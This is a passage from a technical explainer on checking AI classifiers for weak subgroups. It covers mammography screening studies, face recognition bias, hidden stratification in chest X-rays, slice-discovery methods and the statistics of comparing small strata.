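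The highest and lowest values in that range are weak evidence against consistency because they come from small samples. The highest comes from 28 mammograms taken on Canon machines. The lowest comes from 67 mammograms with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue. The published percentages imply that only seven of those 67 were free of cancer and that the program cleared three of them.

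The result for density is harder to dismiss. Sensitivity was 86.3% in the fattiest breasts and 42.1% in extremely dense ones; the latter works out to 8 of 19 cancers. Even with so few cases, the upper limit of its 95% interval is only about 64%. Specificity rose from 91.8% to 97.1%. The program seldom flagged extremely dense breasts, but 8 of its 14 flags there were correct, close to its overall PPV of 63.8%.

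The classifier's negative results also look dependable for extremely dense breasts, since 204 of 215 were correct, a negative predictive value (NPV) of 94.9%, compared with 94.1% in the whole test. But only 8.3% of the mammograms of extremely dense breasts showed cancer, and a negative result lowered the chance of cancer to 5.1%. In the whole test, a negative result lowered it from 24.5% to 5.9%. A woman with extremely dense breasts therefore learns little from a negative result, despite the high NPV.

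A lower threshold for dense breasts might find more of these cancers. We can't tell from the published AUROCs, because each one equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. An AUROC computed from yes-or-no answers instead of scores has this property, and it describes only one threshold. Yamaguchi and colleagues also left out cancers that doctors could not see on the mammogram. If dense tissue hid many of those, sensitivity in ordinary use would be even lower.

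### Social groups and machines

Kelly and colleagues also compared Google's program with the first human reader within groups defined by age, ethnicity, local deprivation and breast density, and saw no notable differences. This comparison addresses whether replacing a reader with the program would leave any group worse off, but not whether the program is equally reliable for every group. If both had found 60% of the cancers in one group and 40% in another, the comparison would have shown no gap in either. To examine reliability across groups, they compared the program's predicted risks with outcomes, and found that it somewhat overcalled cancer in Asian women and in women aged 50 to 59, mainly at thresholds outside the range they used.

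Most groups contained too few cancers to settle either question. Only 21 of the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity had cancer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms, so this group would have to be roughly ten times as large.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the same program as a replacement for the second of the two people who normally read each British mammogram. Pairs of specialists from a panel of 22 decided the cases that needed a further opinion. Screening with the program found 49.2% of the 723 cancers among the 45,602 women, and screening without it found 48.0%. Again, there were no notable differences between the two within subgroups, though fewer than 300 women had cancer in 25 of the 29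 subgroups. The study adds little independent support, because the women came from two of the same five services and appear to be largely the same people.

Warren and colleagues found one warning sign. Among 35 cancers imaged on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with the program than without it, with a 95% interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference. Siemens machines supplied 0.9% of the program's training images but make up 16% of the machines in the British screening programme. Kelly and colleagues had many more Siemens images, from about 22% of the women in their study, and found performance essentially consistent between manufacturers. The larger sample deserves more weight, but the shortage of Siemens training images is a good reason to keep checking performance on those machines.

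The difference was clearer between two machines from the same manufacturer. The program recalled (asked back for further tests) 6.3% of the 77,840 women imaged on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of the 4,692 imaged on a newer one. Only 4% of the women in the study had been imaged on the newer model, so its higher rate barely affected the overall recall rate.

Kelly and colleagues ran the program on new patients at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. At first it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold. They attribute the high recall rates partly to newer machines and partly to changes in the patients and the readers. The program still ranked the images well, with an AUROC for individual breasts of 0.98 in both the old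 and the new data, but the old threshold no longer suited the new images.

### Face recognition

Comparing error rates between groups became a public issue through face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify people in photographs as men or women. They grouped the faces by sex and skin type together, which can reveal a larger gap than grouping by either alone. One program's error rate was 34.4 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

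According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that work prompted tests of face recognition, which matches photographs of the same person, by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* says the 2019 tests covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. One-to-one matching checks whether two photographs show the same face, as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many matching searches a collection for a given face, and a false match can put an innocent person on a list of suspects. In announcing the results, NIST noted that some one-to-many algorithms did not have high false-match rates in any group, and that the ones that performed most evenly across groups were also among the most accurate.

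The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the Cognitec program that British police use to search the Police National Database for people in still images, such as frames from security cameras. The main measure was the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a match. DIGIT gives the rate as 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. An average over all searches would therefore depend mostly on the racial mix of the people police searched for.

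These rates apply to certain settings of the program, as the Home Office stressed in a statement quoted in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but loses some true ones. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police successfully opposed a measure to reduce the bias, after complaining that the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

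The rates also apply only to one version of one product. Cognitec released the software in 2020 and has updated it several times since. In recent slides, NIST's Grother shows broad gains in accuracy up to 2026 and lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* still gives error rates by age, sex and race for one-to-one algorithms, in a table updated in March 2025. For one-to-many searches, the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims to be in the top tier for fairness in false matches. A police force needs results for the version and threshold it uses.

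### When a split changes the verdict

Whether Google's program recalls too many women depends on whether they have been screened before. Overall, it recalled 6.5% of women and the first human reader recalled 5.5%. Among women at their first screening, it recalled 7.1% and the reader 11.8%, and it found at least as many cancers as the reader. The rates at repeat screenings must therefore have been about 6.4% for the program and 4.5% for the reader. Kelly and colleagues point out that readers have no earlier images for comparison at a first screening. The program never uses earlier images, so their absence doesn't affect it. A screening service could reasonably use the program only for first screenings.

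In this case, as with clips, dense tissue and new machines, the property changes the image or the information available to whoever reads it. Performance varied much less by screening service or local deprivation, neither of which directly changes what a mammogram looks like. In face recognition, ethnicity and sex do affect the features that the program compares. This pattern comes from a handful of studies, but it suggests starting the list of strata with properties that alter the input.

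Nearly everyone who attends screening is cancer-free, so researchers can detect a modest change in false alarms long before they can detect a similar change in missed cancers. Ambinder and colleagues had 2,473 cancer-free women with clips but only 20 with cancer. Their study therefore gives good evidence about false alarms but little evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. The same caution applies to most of the British subgroups.

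A real difference in performance between groups may still not matter to someone reading a result. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) separate differences that affect only sensitivity or specificity from those that also change the likelihood ratio, and so the chance of disease after a result. In 1,781 women who had cervical smear tests, age, study setting and the result of a virus test all affected sensitivity or specificity, but only some of these differences also changed the likelihood ratio.

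Splitting results by type of input can also show that a feature of the input affects the reliability of one answer more than the other. A biopsy clip makes an elevated rating from Transpara less reliable but hardly affects a low one. Extremely dense tissue reduces the reliability of a clearance from the Japanese program more than that of a flag. A hospital that labelled both groups only as "less accurate" would not know which results to check.

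Splitting results by type of input cannot reveal a problem in people whom the researchers left out. Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded women who had had breast surgery, so they could not have found the kind of false alarms that Ambinder and colleagues found. Both British studies excluded women with breast implants. Researchers also cannot split results by a feature that nobody has recorded, such as a drainage tube visible on a chest X-ray.

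## Finding failing kinds of input that nobody has labelled

Chest X-ray collections often record whether a patient has a pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air leaking into the chest, but not whether a drain is visible in the image. Doctors insert the drain to let the air out, so a visible drain usually means the patient has already been treated. A classifier that learns to recognise drains will score well on treated patients and badly on untreated ones, who are the patients it could help.

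Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A hidden stratum is a subset of cases that no recorded label identifies and on which the classifier performs differently. Medical labels can hide many such subsets because they are coarse. "Lung cancer", for instance, covers tumours of different densities, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. Testing on new images doesn't reveal the problem if the test labels are as coarse as the training labels. In a longer paper with the same title, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) added experiments on everyday photographs.

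### Four causes

They proposed that a classifier might do worse on a hidden stratum because the stratum is rare in the training data, its training labels are often wrong, the features that matter are subtle, or its examples lack an irrelevant feature that usually accompanies the right answer.

The photographs came from CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small images in 20 broad classes, each with five equally common subclasses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network only on the broad classes, then measured its accuracy on each subclass. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 points lower than on its class as a whole. Chance explains only part of this, because when they shuffled the subclass labels within each class, the variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by an average of 66%. They then damaged the training data for one subclass at a time, by removing three quarters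 of its images or giving a quarter of them random wrong labels.

| Accuracy | Full training data | Most of the subclass removed | A quarter of its labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All marine mammals | 69% | 65% | 67% |
| Dolphins | 78% | 64% | 73% |
| All outdoor scenes | 87% | 82% | 82% |
| Mountains | 90% | 71% | 73% |

Removing most of the mountains lowered accuracy on mountains by 19 points, but accuracy on all outdoor scenes fell by only 5. Mountains make up a fifth of that class, so the drop on mountains accounts for about 4 of the 5 points. A developer who saw only the 82% would have no reason to suspect mountains in particular.

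To study subtle features, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. It had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. It found all 192 moderately displaced fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist described as subtle and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. They link the cervical result to rarity, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the network found 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, which occur lower down the bone and were rarer still. There were only 29 of these, however, so that figure is less certain.

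Rarity explains even less in their next experiment, on X-rays of limbs that radiologists had labelled "normal" or "abnormal" during routine work. The overall AUROC was 0.91. It was 0.98 for metal implants, the rarest of the three kinds of abnormality they examined, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, the most common. Metal is very bright on an X-ray, whereas joint wear is often subtle. A radiologist who reviewed the images found that the original labels had also missed more of the degenerative disease, marking only 60% of it as abnormal, compared with 85% of the metal implants. The experiment cannot separate the effect of poor labels from that of subtle features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave minor wear out of their reports, in which case the classifier's weakness matters little to patients.

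The weakness with pneumothorax matters much more. The test used a published network trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a chest drain and 0.77 without one. Four in five pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been treated. PPV was 90% with a drain and 60% without. Some of the PPV gap may come from the base rate, since most people with a chest drain have had a pneumothorax or something like it, but AUROC does not depend on the base rate. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) describes a similar problem in photographs of skin, where dermatologists sometimes draw markings next to a lesion.

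### Three ways to look

In one approach, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion, specialists list in advance every subclass that might matter, label each test case by subclass and calculate performance for each one. A professional body could agree on a standard list, which would make results comparable between products. However, the labelling takes a lot of expert time, and the list contains only the subclasses its writers thought of. The list also becomes out of date when a new treatment leaves a new kind of mark on the image.

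In error auditing, a specialist looks through the false alarms and missed cases for any feature that is more common there than among the correct answers, then labels that feature throughout the test set to measure its effect. This is how a radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the network missed had no drain.

The invented chest-image example shows why this can work. Suppose the hospital had never recorded which machine took each image. The portable machine took 80 of the 125 diseased images that the classifier missed (64%), but only 120 of the 525 it found (23%). A radiologist who can recognise a portable image would probably notice the difference. Auditing needs much less labelling than a full list, but it depends on what the reviewer can see. It is also poor at finding rare subclasses. If the classifier had missed eight of the ten images showing a rare form of the disease,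 the reviewer would have to spot those eight among the 125 missed images.

The remaining approach uses an algorithm to group the cases. Just before a network produces its output, it represents each image as a long list of numbers, called internal features. Images that the network treats alike have similar lists. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide all the test images with a given true label into two to five clusters by these features. They then picked pairs of clusters that had more than 100 images each and very different error rates, for a person to compare.

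For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster showed a drain, so someone comparing the two had a good chance of noticing the drains. In CIFAR-100, bears made up 36% of the high-error cluster of carnivores and 6% of the low-error one. Clustering failed on the limb X-rays, where degenerative disease, the subset with the worst performance, made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other. The method takes little effort, but it can find only subsets that the network's features separate, and somebody still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

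### A commercial system that did not lose accuracy

In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested Annalise CXR on subclasses they had listed in advance. Annalise CXR is a commercial program that detects 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains. Researchers at Annalise.ai, which sells the program, ran the study, with Oakden-Rayner as a co-author. Three chest radiologists labelled 2,557 examinations, of which 166 showed a simple pneumothorax and 49 a tension pneumothorax, a dangerous form that pushes the organs in the middle of the chest to one side. The program's AUROC was 0.981 for the simple form and 0.997 for the tension form.

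Seah and colleagues then calculated the AUROC separately for patients without a drain, patients without air under the skin, patients without fractures, and patients who were not upright for the X-ray. They decided that a drop of more than 0.05 would matter to patients, and counted a subgroup as no worse if the confidence interval for the difference excluded a drop that large. All four subgroups passed for both forms of pneumothorax.

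The result rules out a failure as large as the one in the older network, whose AUROC was 0.10 lower without drains than overall. Smaller failures are still possible and could be serious. An AUROC of 0.981 means that the program puts 1.9% of pairs in the wrong order, and a loss of 0.05 would raise that to 6.9%. For tension pneumothorax, the error rate would rise from 0.3% to 5.3%. A loss just under the 0.05 margin could arise if one in ten undrained pneumothoraces scored no higher than a typical image without a pneumothorax, while the rest scored as well as before. The program would probably miss the patients with the low scores.

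Seah and colleagues compared each subgroup with the whole test set, which includes that subgroup, and this makes gaps look smaller. Of the 49 patients with a tension pneumothorax, 39 had no drain, so most of the patients were in both groups being compared. Comparing those 39 directly with the ten who had drains would show a gap more clearly, though ten patients are too few for a precise answer. The researchers acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect subtle differences. They also took the test images from the same population as the training images.

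They attribute the program's resilience to training it on labels for drains and other findings as well as pneumothorax. As circumstantial evidence, they note that AUROC fell most in patients who were not upright, the only one of the four properties for which the program had no training labels. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when a patient is lying down, which could explain the drop. Other developers have tackled the shortcut more directly. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes training a program on outlines of the collapsed lung's edge, which mark the relevant part of the image. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded images with drains and reports AUROCs above 0.94, which drains therefore cannot have inflated.

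### Slice discovery

Computer scientists often call a stratum a "slice" and the automatic search for hidden strata "slice discovery". *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presented a three-step method that finds clusters and describes them in words.

Domino first turns each test image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions, which also gives an image and a matching phrase similar embeddings.

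It then clusters the images by appearance and by type of error at the same time. Each cluster j has a size, a typical region of embeddings, a mix of true labels and a mix of answers from the classifier. For an image with embedding z, true label y and answer ŷ, the method calculates

Σ P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

summing over the clusters, and adjusts the clusters until the logarithms of these values add up to as much as possible over all the images. If γ is zero, only appearance matters. A larger γ favours clusters whose members share one type of error, such as false alarms. These must be images that the classifier did not train on, because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains, a deep network fits its training data almost perfectly and leaves few errors there to study.

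To describe a cluster, Domino averages the cluster's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. For a cluster of snowy photographs of cars, this would remove roughly what all cars share and leave something close to "snow". Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches what is left.

Nobody knows every hidden stratum in a real data set, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted some. They built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, in which a known subset was rare, had noisy labels or lacked a misleading correlate. These are three of the four causes above, and the settings did not cover the fourth, subtle features. Domino identified the planted subset in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the subset's name or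 a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the cause. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like this could give developers a false sense of security, which is a reasonable worry because Domino missed the planted subset in almost two thirds of the settings.

For classifiers trained in the usual way, using CLIP's embeddings of photographs identified the planted subsets much more accurately than using the classifier's own features, but the gap was far smaller when a misleading correlate caused the failures. A classifier that relies on a correlate has to represent it somehow, which may be why simple clustering of internal features separated the pneumothoraces with drains from those without, but failed on joint disease. For misleading correlates, simply sorting the photographs into the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino's clustering.

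### Whether people can use the clusters

A hospital cannot use Domino to sort new cases into its clusters, because the method needs each case's true label. To sort them without labels, the hospital first needs someone to describe in words what a cluster contains.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can correctly describe the kinds of input on which a model fails. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and collected groups of photographs in which it often failed to detect an aeroplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from a rival method, PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the network's misses. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of up to 20 photographs and, for each group, described the kind of image on which they thought the network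 did badly. The researchers then found other photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its average for that object.

Of the 180 descriptions, 136 could be tested. Among these, 73% of the descriptions of Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 35% for the random samples. Only the difference between Domino and the random samples was statistically significant. Looking through random misses is a crude way to audit errors by hand, so Domino roughly doubled the success rate of hand auditing, at least for students looking at familiar objects.

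The students could not judge whether a description was correct by how well it fitted the photographs. When a description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods cause this because they select for errors. Suppose that a network misses 30% of trains, whether or not there is snow. A method might collect the snowy trains that the network missed and leave out those it found, and the group would look like convincing evidence that snow causes the errors. A description therefore needs checking on fresh images. The students also interpreted the same group differently. All three students who saw a group agreed on its description for only 25% of groups, including one described as "broccoli on pizza", and all three gave different descriptions for 30%.

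### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods use language models to describe the kinds of input that fail. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. One clusters images and then describes the clusters. The other first labels each image with attributes, such as "night" or "blurred", and then searches for combinations with many errors. Labelling first gives groups that are easier to understand, but the labels may be poor and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 9,120 combinations of three attribute values, some of which will have a high error rate by chance. *HiBug2* narrows the search by generating attributes that suit the task and are likely to be associated with errors.

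*GH-ESD* (2025) reverses the usual order by first having a language model propose ways in which a program that locates objects might fail. A second model, which accepts both images and text, then checks each proposal against particular regions of the images. The project also provides a test set of real failures that experts marked by hand, which is more realistic than one made of planted failures. *VISLIX* (2025) lets a user explore the groups on screen and search in ordinary language. Some of Johnson and colleagues' students had asked for something similar, to see how the network performed on other photographs that fitted their description.

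*CB-SLICE* (2026) points out that a second model used to write the descriptions has no access to the reasons for the classifier's answers, so it may describe something visible in the images that had nothing to do with the errors. *CB-SLICE* instead takes its explanations from the concepts that the classifier used. This works only for classifiers that first estimate a set of named concepts and then calculate their answer from those.

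Text classifiers have hidden strata too, such as comments about a particular group of people where the classifier often misses abuse. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm choose which errors to show a person, who judged whether they belonged to the same stratum. For several strata of toxic comments, the method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. People had already defined these strata, so the experiment measured how much labelling the method saves more than whether it can find unexpected problems. *CASPER* (2026) proposes using strata to decide which tests to repeat first when a system built on a language model changes.

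The largest recent medical test appears in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). It used 223,228 chest X-rays from a collection with more than 80 recorded properties, far more than most hospitals have. Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart and set aside 22,281 images for testing. They compared 17 groups defined by recorded properties, such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, with 15 groups found by a simplified slice-discovery method.

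| Range across groups | Recorded properties | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The discovered groups differ more on every measure, and Bissoto and colleagues conclude that slice discovery is practical and effective. The most extreme group is weak evidence for that. Its accuracy was 61%, its sensitivity 98% and its specificity 2%, and it stood out mainly because the classifier had flagged nearly everything in it. The method uses the classifier's predictions to form the groups, so this group largely corresponds to an output type. When a classifier flags every image in a group, accuracy there equals the PPV. The published figures imply a PPV of roughly 58% for the whole test set, so flags in this group were about as reliable as flags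 overall. Grouping by predictions also means that a group of mostly unflagged images will have low sensitivity whatever the images look like.

Groups are more informative when the recorded properties don't distinguish them. Two such groups consisted largely of images with tubes or other devices, but the classifier found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. The first figure is imprecise, but its 95% interval, about 21% to 57%, lies above the second's, which ends at about 19%. None of the recorded properties explained the difference, so a radiologist would have to look at the images to find out what separates the two groups.

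## Deciding whether a difference is real and what causes it

Bissoto and colleagues tested a classifier on two groups of chest X-rays showing tubes or other devices. It found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one group and 15% in the other. A gap like this may vanish in a repeat test on new patients. Even if it persists, it may come from the base rate, the threshold or the mix of patients, in which case a better classifier might not remove it. It makes sense to check for chance first, because a gap due to chance needs no further explanation.

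### Intervals for a single stratum

Suppose a classifier finds 18 of 20 true cases in one stratum and 180 of 200 in another. Its sensitivity is 90% in both, but the first figure is much less certain, since two more missed cases would have made it 80%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the test on many new samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

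The simplest formula, the Wald interval, works badly for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. For 18 of 20 it gives 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, cannot go above 100%. For a share p of n cases, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

[np + z²/2 ± z √(np(1 − p) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For 18 successes in 20 cases, the formula gives (19.92 ± 3.26) / 23.84, or 70% to 97%. For 180 in 200, it gives 85% to 93%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains that the formula in effect adds about four imaginary cases, half of them successes, which matters only when there are few real cases.

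For sensitivity, n counts only the true cases. In Anglin's example, 300 of a researcher's 2,000 texts contain the idea the classifier should find. If the classifier finds 88% of them, the interval is 83.8% to 91.2%. With only 30 such texts, the interval would be 71.9% to 95.5%, no matter how many other texts there were. The table shows roughly how many true cases a stratum needs when sensitivity is about 90%, and how many images it would take to get them at the base rates of the two machines in the invented chest-image example.

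| Width of the 95% interval | True cases | Images at a 5% base rate (fixed) | Images at a 20% base rate (portable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 40 | 800 | 200 |
| 10 points | 140 | 2,800 | 700 |
| 6 points | 390 | 7,800 | 1,950 |
| 4 points | 870 | 17,400 | 4,350 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. Other measures can need far more data than sensitivity does. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for calculating intervals on 24 medical imaging tasks. Depending on the task, measure and method, it took between a few dozen and several thousand cases for the intervals to contain the true value as often as they should.

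These formulas assume that the cases are independent. A classifier tends to be right on all of a patient's X-rays or wrong on all of them, so four X-rays of one patient carry less information than X-rays of four patients. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the number of images divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. With 200 images, four per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the sample carries about as much information as 80 independent images.

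Comparing two strata requires an interval for the difference between them, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. If a classifier finds 180 of 200 true cases on one machine (interval 85% to 93%) and 165 of 200 on another (77% to 87%), the two intervals overlap. But the interval for the 7.5-point difference runs from about 1 to 14 points, which excludes zero. In the invented chest-image example, sensitivity is 30 points lower on the portable machine, with an interval of 23 to 37 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

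### Testing many strata

A statistical test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the strata did not truly differ. Researchers usually call a gap significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But an evaluator who runs 20 independent tests at that level has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result even if none of the strata truly differ.

The Holm correction keeps the chance of even one such false finding to at most 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If five strata give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.40, the first two pass because they are below 0.010 and 0.0125. The third fails because it is above 0.0167, so only the first two count as significant. Without the correction,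 the first four would have.

A permutation test can produce a p-value for almost any measure, including AUROC. The evaluator calculates the gap between two groups, shuffles the group labels among the patients without changing their scores or true conditions, and recalculates the gap. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) recommends dividing every gap by its estimated standard error. Otherwise, the test can give a significant result when the measure of interest is the same in both groups but something else, such as the base rate, differs.

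*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) combines these methods in a free software toolbox for medical imaging. A user supplies the classifier's predictions, the true answers and whatever is known about the patients and images. The toolbox calculates Wilson intervals for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, runs the permutation test with the standard-error adjustment, and applies the Holm correction.

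To limit the number of tests, the toolbox compares each subgroup with its complement instead of with every other subgroup, so 20 subgroups need 20 tests instead of 190. When several properties define a subgroup, the complement contains only people who differ in all of them. For example, the toolbox would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, and leave out young men and older women. The contrast is sharp, but the gap could come from age, sex or both.

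Even with a correction, the worst of many strata tends to look worse than it is. If a classifier has a true sensitivity of 90% in each of 20 strata, with 20 true cases in each, there is a 59% chance that at least one stratum will show a sensitivity of 75% or lower. On fresh cases, that stratum would probably score close to 90%.

Fresh data matter most for subgroups that an algorithm found by searching for errors. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) suggests assigning new patients to these subgroups and checking whether the predicted gaps reappear. It warns that very small subgroups often give unstable results, and recommends checking whether the overall pattern holds without the smallest ones.

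### Partial pooling

If new cases are hard to get, results from other strata can improve the estimate for a small one. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) notes that separate estimates can exaggerate the differences between small groups. Partial pooling pulls each estimate towards the overall figure, by an amount that depends on how much data the stratum has:

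pooled estimate = w × sensitivity in the stratum + (1 − w) × overall sensitivity, with w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of true cases in the stratum, and k is the variance of a single result within a stratum divided by the variance of true sensitivity between strata. Suppose overall sensitivity is 90% and true sensitivity varies between strata with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then k = (0.9 × 0.1) / 0.05² = 36. A stratum where the classifier found 14 of 20 true cases has a raw sensitivity of 70%. Its weight w is 20 / (20 + 36), or 0.36, so the pooled estimate is 83%. If the classifier had found 140 of 200, the weight would be 0.85 and the estimate 73%.

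There is some evidence that pooling works. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites results from identical drug trials in which pooled estimates for subgroups predicted outcomes better than standard ones. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses regression to estimate a model's performance for groups of people defined by several properties at once, which quickly become small as properties are added.

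However, pooling can hide a stratum that really is different. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) simulated school test results for ethnic groups within each state. For the smallest groups, with about two sampled students per state, strong pooling increased the error when those students differed from the students whose results were pooled with theirs. In the example above, a true sensitivity of 70% would be a serious problem, and reporting only the pooled 83% would make it look much milder. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the raw count beside the pooled estimate.

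### When "no significant difference" means no information

*Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* (Ngo, Niller and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial screening program on 78 women who had come to a German clinic with breast symptoms. Lunit, which makes the program, is one of the institutions behind the study. Of the women's 156 breasts, 15 had cancer. AUROC was 0.96 in non-dense breasts and 0.99 in dense ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.36).

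This result is almost uninformative because it is based on only 15 cancers, and Ngo and colleagues call the comparison underpowered. At its usual threshold, the program found 8 of the 9 cancers in non-dense breasts and all 6 in dense breasts. The Wilson intervals for sensitivity are 57% to 98% and 61% to 100%, so sensitivity could be much higher in either group than in the other.

There were enough cancer-free breasts to show a clear difference in false alarms. The program flagged 26 of the 70 cancer-free dense breasts (37%, interval 27% to 49%) and 4 of the 71 cancer-free non-dense ones (6%, interval 2% to 14%). The intervals are slightly too narrow, because most women contributed two breasts, but the gap is too large for that to matter. Only 6 of the 32 flags in dense breasts were correct (19%), compared with 8 of the 12 in non-dense breasts (67%). Someone who read only the AUROC comparison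 would wrongly conclude that density made no difference.

The smaller group's sample size largely determines what a test can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, a study needs about 690 true cases in each group. For a drop to 80% it needs about 200, and for a drop to 70%, about 60. By this standard, most subgroups in the British screening studies were too small to reveal a moderate loss of sensitivity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a very small group may never give conclusive evidence, however large the gap. If a system rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all the members of a group of four by chance about 6% of the time, so even four rejections out of four would not be significant at the 5% level.

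*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) measured how much statistical significance depends on sample size by splitting synthetic patients into groups in 15 different ways. Across the splits, the number of significant results had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap between groups. The correlation rose to 0.78 when each gap was divided by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. A list of significant gaps therefore partly reflects which groups had enough patients for the test to detect a gap.

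An evaluator can instead decide in advance how large a gap would matter, as Seah and colleagues did for the chest X-ray program with labels for drains. Anterior, which sells software for approving medical treatment, used a margin of 5 percentage points in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026). If the whole interval for a gap lies within the margin, the groups perform similarly enough. If it lies wholly outside, the gap matters. If it crosses the margin, the result is inconclusive. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a subgroup without a significant gap as unresolved and reporting the smallest gap the test could have detected. If harm seems likely in a group too small to test, the paper suggests examining which features the system uses and how the group's circumstances might affect them.

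### Measures that change with the stratum

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, the next question is whether the measure can be compared between the strata. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 in each of two strata of 2,000 cases, with base rates of 5% and 40%.

| Invented strata | 5% base rate | 40% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| True positives and missed cases | 80 and 20 | 640 and 160 |
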